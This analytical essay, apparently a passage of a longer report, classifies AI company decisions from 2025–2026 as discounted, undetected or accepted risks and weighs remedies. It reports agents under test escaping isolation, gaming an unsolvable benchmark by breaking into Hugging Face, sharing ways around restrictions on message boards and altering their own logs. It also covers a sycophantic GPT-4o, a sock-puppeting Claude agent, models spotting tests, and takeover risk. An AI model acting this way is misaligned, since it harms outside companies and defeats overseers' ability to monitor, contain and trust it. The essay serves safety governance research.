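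The review appeared in a report that argues for precaution, and it tested the critics' examples, which are a small and unusual set. Critics complain about false alarms that led to expensive action and have no reason to list those that everybody ignored, like most of the 291 in the example above. The review is therefore some evidence that governments seldom act on false alarms, perhaps because they wait for strong evidence, but it is not evidence that most warnings are true.

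False alarms can also make people less likely to send or read the next true warning. Chernov and colleagues list a "high frequency of unconfirmed alerts" as an obstacle to passing on information about risk. An engineer whose last five warnings came to nothing may not report a sixth, and her manager may not read it if she does.

They also compare the cost of prevention with the cost of disaster. A few years before the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident, young specialists proposed spending about $50 million on structures to protect the plant from a very large tsunami. The accident may eventually cost more than $200 billion, or four thousand times as much.

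The comparison is unfair to the managers who turned the proposal down, because it counts only the warning that came true. In the first example above, preventing nine disasters would mean acting on 300 warnings, or about 33 for each disaster. At $50 million per warning, preventing one disaster would cost nearly $1.7 billion. If the protection worked, that would still be far less than a loss of $200 billion, and paying would be worthwhile as long as at least one such warning in 4,000 was true.

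Few decisions are that lopsided. Withdrawing a drug on a weak suspicion can harm the patients it was helping, and a regulator who withdrew 33 drugs to stop one bad one might do more harm than good.

Prevented disasters are even harder to count than false alarms. Frances Kelsey is famous largely because thalidomide injured thousands of children in other countries. If Grünenthal had tested the drug on pregnant rabbits in 1956 and quietly dropped it, hardly anyone would know that a disaster had been possible.

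In 84 percent of the Dutch voluntary reports, somebody caught the mistake before it did any damage. Most of the reports came from local building inspectors and structural engineers, whose job is to find such mistakes, so the figure doesn't measure the share of all mistakes that people catch in time.

Chernov and colleagues asked about hidden risks before an accident. Over ten months they ran seminars for 422 managers and employees of a large industrial company, in a project covering four of its production sites. Participants disclosed 104 lesser problems and seven critical risks, any of which could have killed people, shut down a plant for a long time or seriously damaged the environment. Senior managers took control of the critical risks, and the researchers say this prevented potential accidents.

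The project may have prevented accidents, but it had no comparison sites where managers left the risks alone, and a serious hazard can exist for decades without causing an accident. The results are better evidence about transmission failure. The sites weren't typical, because the company had suffered a string of incidents and chose them for being critical, but they were plants in normal operation, and staff there had been keeping serious risks from their senior managers. Hidden warnings are therefore not a rare feature found only in organisations heading for disaster.

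### Which conclusions about frequency survive

In long-established industries, hazards that were new to everybody seem to cause only a small share of accidents. The chemical and building samples both show a small share, though both probably miss some cases because investigators can record only the causes they recognise. Investigators took four years to explain the buckled pipe at Macondo. There is no good reason to expect the same low share for a new technology, because nobody has had time to write reference books on its hazards.

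The drug data also indicate that several years often pass between the first published sign of harm and a drug's withdrawal. They don't show how much of that time regulators and companies spent discounting good evidence and how much they spent waiting for it.

It is uncertain whether firms more often discount a danger or fail to detect it. The Board's figures suggest that discounting is more common, but they come from only 37 accidents, and many of the causes it recorded could be either. The share of disasters in which somebody knowingly accepted the risk is even less certain. The only survey here that counted knowingly accepted risks dealt largely with minor damage, and the people best placed to report that a risk was accepted have strong reasons not to.

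## Recent AI incidents sorted the same way

The public record is fairly detailed on several decisions that AI companies made in 2025 and 2026. None led to a disaster on the scale of the historical cases. The worst outcome was a break-in at another company, which lost private code and data, and there are no reports that anyone died as a result. These incidents are closer to near misses, but the sorting rule still applies because each has a hazard, a decider and a date. They include cases where a developer found a danger and held back, which a collection of disasters would leave out.

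### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, behaviour that AI researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI saw by Sunday that something was wrong and began restoring the old version on Monday.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what the company knew beforehand. OpenAI trains a model partly by scoring its answers and adjusting it to give more answers that score well. For this update, the company added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened the main score, which had limited flattery. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately,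 and BP's engineers at Macondo had also judged their choices one at a time.

Before the launch, the model generally did well in standard tests and in an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, though they were worried mostly about its tone and style. OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, although its staff had been discussing the risk for a while. The company relied on the metrics and launched the model despite the testers' doubts.

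The A/B test was a poor way to settle the matter because it relied on users' ratings, their preferences between answers and how much they used the model. If people like being flattered, sycophancy will improve a model's results on such a test. The training and the test therefore shared a weakness, as *Challenger*'s two O-rings did.

OpenAI discounted this risk. We can be fairly confident of this because the company calls the launch "the wrong call" and describes the warning it overrode. The best argument against this classification is that testers noticed the model's odd manner but not a danger to anyone's mental health, so the more serious hazard was arguably undetected. But staff already knew that sycophancy was a risk in this model, and taking the testers seriously would have been enough to delay the launch.

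### How agents under test broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could hack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which it also sells, and the other was an experimental model it did not plan to release. The models worked as agents, carrying out long computer tasks without a person directing each step. For the test, OpenAI had turned off some of the safeguards its products use so it could see the models' full ability, and it relied on an isolated environment to contain them.

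The agents got out, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and took four private collections of code and some internal data. They also entered systems belonging to customers of other companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research studied the agents' behaviour with OpenAI's permission. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had been communicating through an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack, which they recognised was outside their assigned tasks.

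Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could solve in the intended way. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, no model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board came from that group. The agents looked for ways to cheat instead. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents believed the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, but METR's understanding is that OpenAI had not built such a check.

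### What OpenAI's staff had already seen

OpenAI's report is more useful than METR's for sorting the case because it covers the company's response. It describes three earlier occasions when staff learned that agents were getting past their restrictions.

| Date in 2026 | What staff had seen | What happened next | Verdict | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent using a message board, and forbidden access to the internet | Agents went on doing both | Discounted, possibly a transmission failure | Low |
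| 27 June | An alert, traced to agents that were using a message board to move through the network | The evaluation continued | Discounted | High |
| 5–7 July | Signs that agents had taken administrator-level control of a server | Evaluations resumed after repairs | Discounted | Moderate |

Confidence in the first verdict is low because it is unclear whom the team told in May. The June decision is much easier to classify. Responders had worked out what the agents were doing, and the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. They seem to have had little to gain by letting it continue, since stopping would have delayed only an internal test, not a product launch. They are therefore more likely to have thought the behaviour was harmless than to have expected serious damage and gone ahead.

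In July OpenAI did act. It took the server offline and built a replacement, withdrew the agents' credentials and blocked the flaws it had found. It restarted the evaluations on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again the next day. The repairs addressed how the agents had got out but not why they kept trying. NASA made a similar mistake when it repaired *Columbia*'s heat shield tiles without finding out why the foam came off.

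OpenAI also says that in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Its responders had traced an alert to such a board on 27 June, so for those leaders this was a transmission failure.

The narrower hazard, that agents would attack an outside company, was probably undetected before 11 July. Some agents had used other people's exposed Hugging Face credentials in May, but it is unclear whether anyone at OpenAI noticed then. The agents wrote openly about their plans in their chain of thought, the notes a model produces as it works through a problem. OpenAI says its current system for monitoring these notes would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. At the time, the company mainly monitored its models' coding work, so nobody had read the logs that contained the evidence.

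Unread logs are hard to sort. In most of the historical transmission failures, somebody understood the warning, but it did not reach the person making the decision. Here the company had a record of the plan, but perhaps nobody knew about it. That is more like failing to run a test than ignoring its result, because somebody still had to read the logs to find the plan.

### The German wiki

On 4 September 2026, independent researchers reported in collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* that they had found about 18,000 posts by AI agents on public websites. Most were on a German programming wiki that people had edited only 20 times in the previous decade. Many of the agents identified themselves as OpenAI's. They had the harmless task of looking up facts under time pressure, but they used the wiki to share answers and ways around their restrictions. The researchers think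 these were probably not the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

The posts on that wiki began on 24 May. Internet addresses linked to OpenAI first visited it on 21 June, and the agents almost entirely stopped posting the next day. The researchers infer that OpenAI's staff found the wiki and intervened. The timing fits, but the posting could have stopped for another reason. Stronger evidence comes from OpenAI employees who told Reuters that they had known about the wiki for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*). OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone and did not say when it had learned of the wiki. If the June visitors were its staff, the company had known for nearly eleven weeks before the researchers published.

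In *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that OpenAI knew about the wiki agents' behaviour while it was making the decisions that led to the Hugging Face attack. Somebody at the company probably did, but the on-call staff may not have known on 27 June, and how to judge their decision depends on what they had been told. If OpenAI did shut down the wiki agents on 22 June, it had already decided that one message board was worth stopping, which makes the decision five days later harder to defend. Confidence is moderate that staff knew of the wiki before the attack, and low that the people running the hacking tests did.

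### California's case for a harsher verdict

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and accuses the company of knowingly developing advanced models without adequate safeguards, which suggests accepted risk. The complaint also says OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that agents had escaped, which leaves open whether the company discounted the risk or failed to detect it.

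OpenAI knew that it had turned off safeguards on models that were good at hacking. But it knowingly accepted the risk of an attack only if the people in charge also expected the isolated environment to fail. By early July they had good reason to doubt the environment, but they had just repaired it, and nothing public shows that they expected another escape.

The complaint also alleges that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). This number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the episodes were and how many came before July. If dozens of earlier episodes had ended harmlessly, staff may have come to regard them as routine, which Diane Vaughan called normalization of deviance. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a problem that every major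 AI company has identified.

No court has ruled on these allegations. The lawsuit could still bring out evidence that changes how the incidents are sorted, as litigation over Vioxx did when it brought out emails showing what Merck's scientists believed about the drug.

### Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic had a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, that was much better at hacking than the company's earlier models. Anthropic withheld it from general release and gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their own software.

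The danger seems to have been real, though its size is uncertain. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. In July Anthropic reported, in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, that the model and one researcher had found an attack on HAWK, a proposed American standard for digital signatures. The model worked for 60 hours, at a cost of about $100,000. Experts had examined HAWK for two years without finding this attack. Nobody had deployed HAWK yet, and its designers withdrew it the next day.

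This decision can be classified with high confidence as "detected and acted on", because Anthropic had evidence of a serious hazard and gave up a general release because of it. Its motives are less certain, since announcing that a model is too capable to sell widely is also good publicity. But the company did keep the model from most potential users while it prepared safeguards.

Hacking ability is also easier to act on than a tester's feeling that a chatbot is slightly off. Whether a model broke into a test system is a clear result, so it is harder to explain away. Anthropic could also restrict the model's release instead of launching it fully or cancelling it, much as drug regulators can restrict a medicine without banning it. The organisations that received the model could use its dangerous ability for defence.

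The restriction on this class of model lasted about two months, until Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public on 9 June. Its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model, which shows that Anthropic still thought the underlying ability was dangerous. Whether Anthropic accepted a serious risk depends on how often it expected the safeguards to fail. Most likely, it knowingly accepted a risk it considered small, but confidence in this is low. Waiting longer might not have achieved much, because other developers would have reached the same level by about November if Epoch AI's estimate was right and the trend continued.

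### OpenAI shelves one Astra model and releases another

On 28 September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

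That second problem resembles what happened at Hugging Face, where agents left their assigned tasks to attack another company. This time OpenAI had a planned launch date but shelved the product because of a bad test result. It had gone ahead with launching GPT-4o, though the evidence of a problem was much weaker then. The shelving also counts as "detected and acted on", with fairly high confidence.

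It is harder to say why OpenAI acted on the test result and shelved the model. By September the company had dealt with the Hugging Face attack, the exposure of the wiki and questions from members of Congress. Its managers may have believed the tests, or they may mainly have feared another scandal. If scrutiny was the reason, the company may become less cautious once that scrutiny eases.

OpenAI had been less cautious with the first Astra model only weeks earlier. Nolan reports that the company's own evaluations had found that the model's chain of thought revealed substantially less about potential misbehaviour than that of earlier models. OpenAI released the model anyway, although its plan for preventing another Hugging Face attack relied heavily on monitoring chains of thought. This comes closer to accepted risk than any of OpenAI's other decisions here. OpenAI published the evidence, so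 it knew about the decline, but that doesn't show it thought the consequences would be serious. It is therefore safer to classify the risk as discounted, though with low confidence.

In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. That month it wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that stricter requirements were slowing its releases, which suggests that it had judged the new model against those requirements and decided that it passed. Its reasons for passing the model are less clear than its reasons for shelving GPT-6.1. Developers may have corrected the deception, or they may have trained the model until it did well on those particular tests. Comparing both models on tests the developers had never used would help show which happened, and without that evidence any verdict on the release would be a guess.

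### What outsiders can and cannot see

The sorting rule depends on what decision-makers believed, but METR mostly investigated what the agents did. OpenAI set the scope of the review, which left out the incidents during training, the later break-in to OpenAI's systems and the company's response. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices, and the company could remove non-public information from their report. They wrote that they had noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. They also acknowledged that their wish for companies to invite investigators in future had influenced some of their editorial decisions.

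OpenAI did cooperate in other ways, inviting the team back twice and eventually supplying records of about 1,300 agents' work, though most seemed to be missing a small amount of activity. The records were far too long for three people to read, so the team used GPT-5.6 Sol agents to analyse them, although that model had taken part in the attack. The team caught several errors in this analysis and expected there were others.

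Some of the agents had also tampered with the records. In about 7 percent of the records, METR found places where an agent had made it look as though it had run a different command. All the examples METR found were small tests, but more skilful tampering would have been harder to detect. In the historical cases, investigators only had to worry about people altering the evidence.

Companies also have more reason to announce restraint than to publicise failure. OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack the day after making the connection, but by then Hugging Face had already reported a break-in. OpenAI confirmed the wiki incident only after outsiders had exposed it. Nolan reports that no American law required the company to disclose such events. European law requires companies to report serious incidents within 15 days. The European Commission said it had received a report about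 the wiki incident but would not say when. That date would help establish when OpenAI knew about the incident.

OpenAI appears often here partly because people have looked at it so closely. METR notes that agents from other companies have also set up improvised message boards. According to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), volunteers say they have traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including one for a high school chemistry class. Much of this is unconfirmed, and for most of the newly found sites, nobody has established which company ran the agents.

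## What the pattern implies for where AI effort should go

OpenAI's decisions before the Hugging Face attack mostly count as discounted risk, and two-thirds of the verdicts on the historical disasters fall in the same category. The share of effort to prevent AI disasters that should go into getting managers to believe warnings depends on more than how often they discount them. A common failure may be hard to fix, and fixing it may achieve little if something else then goes wrong.

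### What each remedy does

Reducing undetected risk requires better ways to find out what a model will do. Testers can put a model in situations where misbehaving would help it succeed, such as a task it can finish only by cheating. This works if somebody thinks of the right test in time. George Somers showed in rabbits that thalidomide deformed limbs, but only after the drug had left the German market.

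Interpretability researchers look inside a model for the patterns of activity that produce its answers. In principle, they could find an aim that never shows in the model's behaviour. The nearest counterpart is inspecting an airliner's joints for cracks, which did not save the Aloha aircraft because the airline checked only one pair of joints. A researcher who can recognise only some kinds of deception could similarly miss the others.

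One remedy for discounted risk is independent review, in which people outside the product's chain of command check the evidence and can delay a release. NASA set up a safety office after *Challenger*, but it had little authority and ran no tests of its own on the foam. Reviewers at an AI company would need a veto, access to unreleased models and the computing power to test them.

With protected dissent, an employee who objects gets a written answer, a route to whoever decides, and legal protection against punishment. At OceanGate, David Lochridge complained to a federal agency but dropped the complaint after the company sued him.

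Incident reporting collects near misses in one place so that people can see patterns. It worked badly for Vioxx because few doctors blame a drug for a heart attack. AI companies will probably find it easier to recognise an agent's escape from a test system, as long as someone reads the logs.

A burden of proof on release requires the developer to show that a model is safe enough before releasing it. The same principle for drugs kept thalidomide off the American market, but it failed on *Deepwater Horizon*, where the people who ran the pressure test also decided what counted as a pass. An AI developer should therefore set the pass mark before seeing the test results, and someone else should judge them.

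None of this stops decision-makers who believe the evidence and go ahead anyway. Liability may stop them by making the company pay for the harm. Asbestos claims bankrupted Johns-Manville, but decades too late to protect its workers. Liability is also weak against a catastrophe, because a company can't pay more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion thinks a release has a 1 percent chance of doing $20 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $200 billion, but the company's own expected loss is at most $10 billion, because it can lose no more than $1 trillion. Insurance may not fill the gap. Anthropic warned investors in October 2026 that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

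Licensing lets a regulator refuse permission regardless of what the company wants. American drug regulators kept thalidomide off the market but approved Vioxx, so the protection licensing gives depends on the regulator's judgement.

Rival companies can also agree to hold back together, so that none can argue that a competitor would release a similar model anyway. The submersible industry's custom of outside review was a loose version of this, but Stockton Rush didn't take part. An agreement between AI companies would need a way to check that members comply and a penalty for companies that stay out.

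### Detection, belief and action

To stop a dangerous release, somebody has to detect the danger, the decision-makers have to believe it exists, and then they have to act. The chance of stopping the release is the product of the chances of each step, given that the earlier ones succeeded. With invented values of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6, that chance is 12 percent.

With these values, 88 of every 100 dangerous releases go ahead.

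| Kind of risk | Releases that go ahead, out of 100 | Extra releases stopped if this step never failed |
|---|---|---|
| Undetected | 50 | 12 |
| Discounted | 30 | 18 |
| Accepted | 8 | 8 |

Undetected risks are the largest group, but perfect testing would stop only 12 more releases, because decision-makers would still disbelieve most of the new warnings. Getting decision-makers to believe every warning would stop 18 more. The size of each group therefore doesn't show where effort would do the most good.

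Smaller improvements lead to the same conclusion. Raising detection from 0.5 to 0.9 raises the chance of stopping a release from 12 percent to 21.6 percent, while raising belief from 0.4 to 0.8 raises it to 24 percent. Doing both raises it to 43.2 percent. That gain of 31.2 percentage points is larger than the sum of the two separate gains, 21.6 points, because a test result is more likely to stop a release when people believe it.

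Cost can reverse the order. Suppose the improvement in detection costs $100 million and the improvement in belief costs $200 million. Detection then gains 9.6 points per $100 million and belief gains 6, so a funder with $100 million should pay for detection. Once detection has reached 0.9, however, the work on belief gains 10.8 points per $100 million, which is more than detection gained.

Nobody has an interpretability method that reliably reveals every hidden aim in an AI model, and more money may not produce one soon. By contrast, a company could start answering safety objections in writing next week, though the answers might change few minds.

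The calculation also treats the three steps as more separate than they are. Better tests can help convince managers of a risk as well as detect it, because a clear result is harder to dismiss than a tester's unease. A strict burden of proof can stop a release even when nobody has found the danger, as it did for thalidomide in the United States.

### The case for working on discounted risk

Barkett and colleagues argue that AI safety research has concentrated on what models can do and neglected the organisations that build them. They compare AI companies with NASA before *Challenger*, Boeing before the 737 MAX crashes and the operators of Three Mile Island, and identify four mechanisms.

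Under production pressure, safety work looks like delay, and eventually the people who want to wait have to prove that going ahead is dangerous. In AI, the pressure comes from rival companies and from competition between the United States and China. Prior success gives false assurance when people treat each release without a disaster as evidence that the next will be safe. Structural secrecy occurs when the division of labour keeps information from decision-makers, even if nobody hides it. Safety researchers and product managers at an AI company may see different evidence and answer to different bosses. Independent oversight erodes as regulators come to rely on the companies they regulate. AI developers largely write, apply and enforce their own safety policies, an arrangement Barkett and colleagues compare to Boeing employees certifying Boeing's aircraft.

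Their recommendations follow from these mechanisms:

- Safety staff should be able to halt a release without product managers overruling them, and should report their findings outside the company.
- Before a launch, staff should imagine that it has gone badly wrong and work out which decisions led there.
- Managers should answer safety objections in writing.
- Outside evaluators should not depend on developers for money or access, and should publish what they find, as the NTSB does after air crashes.
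- Staff should be able to report incidents anonymously and without blame, as people in aviation can.
- A model should reach more users in stages, with new evidence of safety required at each one.

They also want developers to treat interpretability as a condition of safety, so they don't think better management is enough. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) likewise argues that AI developers should manage social and organisational processes as other high-risk industries do. One of its examples is the Therac-25, a hospital radiation machine that killed and injured patients in the 1980s while operators and regulators discounted the incidents.

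The best reason to start with these measures is that many are cheap and don't require a scientific breakthrough. The historical cases alone can't justify putting these measures first. Barkett and colleagues write that their cases show "how the dynamics operate, not how often they end in failure".

They admit other limits too. They treat companies and governments too much alike, and the full evidence of normalization exists only after a disaster. Safety researchers have resigned from AI companies, and the companies have revised their safety policies, but this could reflect either normalization or learning under difficult conditions. It is also often unclear whether a model's odd answer is a warning, whereas O-ring erosion is easy to measure.

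They propose a partial test of whether a company is learning or its standards are drifting. Researchers would check whether changes to its safety policy follow new information about safety, or follow competitors' moves and make the policy more permissive. The old versions of these policies are public, so researchers could start now.

People arguing for caution in AI evidently still win sometimes. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after it did badly on alignment tests, and Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release. Barkett and colleagues therefore go too far when they say that the burden of proof in AI has already shifted as it did at NASA.

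### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a rubber seal, an AI model may behave differently when it is being tested. If it behaves well only when it recognises a test, nobody has evidence of the danger, and the risk goes undetected even if managers are willing to listen.

AI models can often recognise tests when asked. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models transcripts from tests and from real use. They scored each model on how often it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 50 percent. The models scored between 76 and 89 percent, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. Because the researchers asked the models directly, the scores don't show whether models look for signs of a test unprompted or behave differently when they find them.

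Models may also reveal less of what they notice. The UK AI Security Institute asked two Claude models, after an interaction, whether it had been a test. Opus 4.6 identified 45.5 percent of the tests and the older Opus 4.5 identified 12.5 percent, according to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026). But the newer model mentioned being tested without prompting 2.3 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for the older one. Researchers who counted only the unprompted remarks would have thought the newer model was less likely to recognize a test.

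There is less evidence that recognising a test changes what a model does. *SayDo* (2026) tested how safely models control robots. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 percent of the episodes in which its reasoning suggested it suspected a test, and in 39 percent of the others. Two other models showed a gap in the same direction. The suspicion may not have caused the difference, because an obviously dangerous task may look more like a test and also be easier to refuse. *SayDo* found that suspicion had no systematic influence on outcomes. In one episode, a model reasoned that it was in a simulated test where the right answer might be to refuse, then did the dangerous task anyway.

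If models do learn to hide misbehaviour, the priorities change. If this halves the chance of detection in the earlier example, from 0.5 to 0.25, only 6 in 100 dangerous releases would be stopped. Detecting every danger would stop 18 more, while believing every warning would stop only 9 more. In general, if both improvements take the same resources, the step that fails more often should get them. When a model can hide its misbehaviour, that step is probably detection, so interpretability and close monitoring of real use should come before work on how managers respond.

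Managers can still be discounting this risk, however, because they know that the tests are unreliable. Anthropic told investors that its ability to measure how well aligned its models are "may decline" as models get better at concealing their aims. A manager who treats a good result on such a test as proof of safety has no evidence of misbehaviour, but she is ignoring evidence that the test could miss it.

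Tests also still catch a lot of misbehaviour. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that a Claude agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, during an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. When a human maintainer got in the way, the agent invented a user to argue that the code was reasonable. OpenAI's agents were also being tested when they attacked Hugging Face. Existing methods can find misbehaviour this blatant, but people have to take the findings seriously.

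### Developers who state the danger and keep building

Anthropic has warned publicly about the dangers of its technology, whereas Grünenthal and Merck played down the dangers of their drugs. In the prospectus for its share sale, the company said that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that its models' abilities might advance faster than its safety measures, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned in September 2026, and that Anthropic's alignment science lead, Evan Hubinger, replied that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet.

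This looks like accepted risk, and better reporting inside the company would not change it. The prospectus alone is weak evidence of belief, because companies have to list risks for investors and their lawyers have good reason to list everything. Amodei's estimate is much better evidence, because he was not required to give it.

But the estimate is about AI as a whole, not one release of Claude. Amodei could believe it and also think that each new model adds very little danger, or that the world is safer with a careful company among the leaders. How to classify the risk therefore depends on which decision is being judged. A leader who believes there is a 10 percent chance of human extinction and keeps building more capable models has accepted that risk. The same leader may judge, perhaps wrongly, that the danger from any single release is small.

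People may build AI systems even if they believe the systems are dangerous. AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) gives two reasons. The harm one person expects from the risk can be small compared with what that person stands to gain, and one developer achieves little by stopping if others continue. Suppose five companies together create a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, and it would fall to 9 percent if one of them stopped. That company would give up its business to reduce the risk by one percentage point, although all five could remove the full ten points by stopping together.

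A dangerous model may also be useful and profitable for a long time before it misbehaves. As the number of developers grows, the outcome depends more on the least cautious one. If ten companies each have a 90 percent chance of holding back a dangerous model, and they decide independently, the chance that all ten hold back is 35 percent.

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training models on human feedback, sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he warned of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, meaning that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge and people could not stop them. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). He also described a "race to the bottom" in which each developer reasons that somebody else will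 go ahead anyway (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). He wants companies to slow down now until they have built the means to do so later.

Christiano was speaking as a private citizen, not for the board. His figures are one expert's judgement, and he admits that few people share his view that companies should pause work on their training algorithms. His point about competition doesn't depend on the figures. He thinks a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

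If decision-makers rarely act on the warnings they believe, licensing and agreements should come first. Suppose the chance of action in the original example is 0.1 instead of 0.6. If decision-makers believed every warning, the number of releases stopped would rise from 2 in 100 to 5 in 100. If they instead acted on every warning they already believe, it would rise to 20 in 100.

Companies are probably much more likely to act on a risk when they have little to lose by doing so. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch, and released another model within weeks. A company that stopped training more capable models might permanently lose its position. So a bad test result can be enough to stop the release of one model, but only a rule that also binds competitors is likely to slow the whole industry.

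Work to convince decision-makers of the danger would still matter under a licensing law. Legislators are unlikely to pass one unless they think the danger is real, and the officials who grant the licences can discount a warning, as the FAA did between the two 737 MAX crashes.

### Whether greater awareness protects AI companies

Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that AI companies know far more about the dangers of their technology than NASA or Boeing did at a similar stage. AI safety is an established field, the largest developers have safety teams, and researchers have published detailed accounts of how models might deceive their developers. If managers already take these ideas seriously, they should discount risks less often than managers did in the historical cases.

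Knowing about a kind of danger is easier than believing that it is present in a product about to be released. The NASA managers who signed the booster waiver knew that a failed joint could kill the crew, but they did not expect a joint to fail. *Columbia*'s managers even had the loss of *Challenger* to learn from. OpenAI's staff had discussed sycophancy before they released the flattering version of GPT-4o.

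Awareness probably helps. Employees now warn the public while the technology is still being developed. OpenAI published a test result showing that its first Astra model had become harder to monitor, but it released the model anyway. Barkett and colleagues argue that awareness can't prevent normalization while the organisation's structure stays the same, though they concede that this is easier to assert than to verify. They also point out that talking about safety is part of some companies' brand. A reputation for caution may make customers and regulators less likely to check.

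Companies could help settle the question by recording every safety objection before a release, what they did about it and what happened next. The record would have to include objections about harms that never happened, which investigators of past disasters almost never had. It would show whether managers at these companies really believe warnings more often, and whether the warnings are accurate enough to justify it.

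### When a dangerous model gets out anyway

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue for a broad set of defences, of which alignment is only one part. They think the most neglected part is resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, which limits how much stopping particular releases can achieve.

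The three-step calculation leaves out the effect of better defences, because it counts releases rather than damage. Suppose each dangerous release does one unit of damage. If 12 in 100 are stopped and better defences halve the damage from the other 88, the total is 44 units. Raising both detection and belief, without better defences, leaves 56.8 units. Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview was partly a resilience measure, because it gave software defenders a head start.

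Resilience suits harms that leave people able to recover and learn. Airlines became safer by studying crashes, each of which destroyed only one aircraft. After the kind of takeover Christiano describes, people might no longer be able to apply the lesson, so protection against that hazard has to come almost entirely from prevention.

Prevention also has to start earlier for AI than it did for drugs and aircraft, which mostly harmed people after approval. One of the models that broke into Hugging Face was experimental and never meant for release, so a licence that covered only products on sale would not have applied to it. Anthropic says its models now write much of its code and do some of its safety research, so a misaligned model could damage that work before any customer used it.
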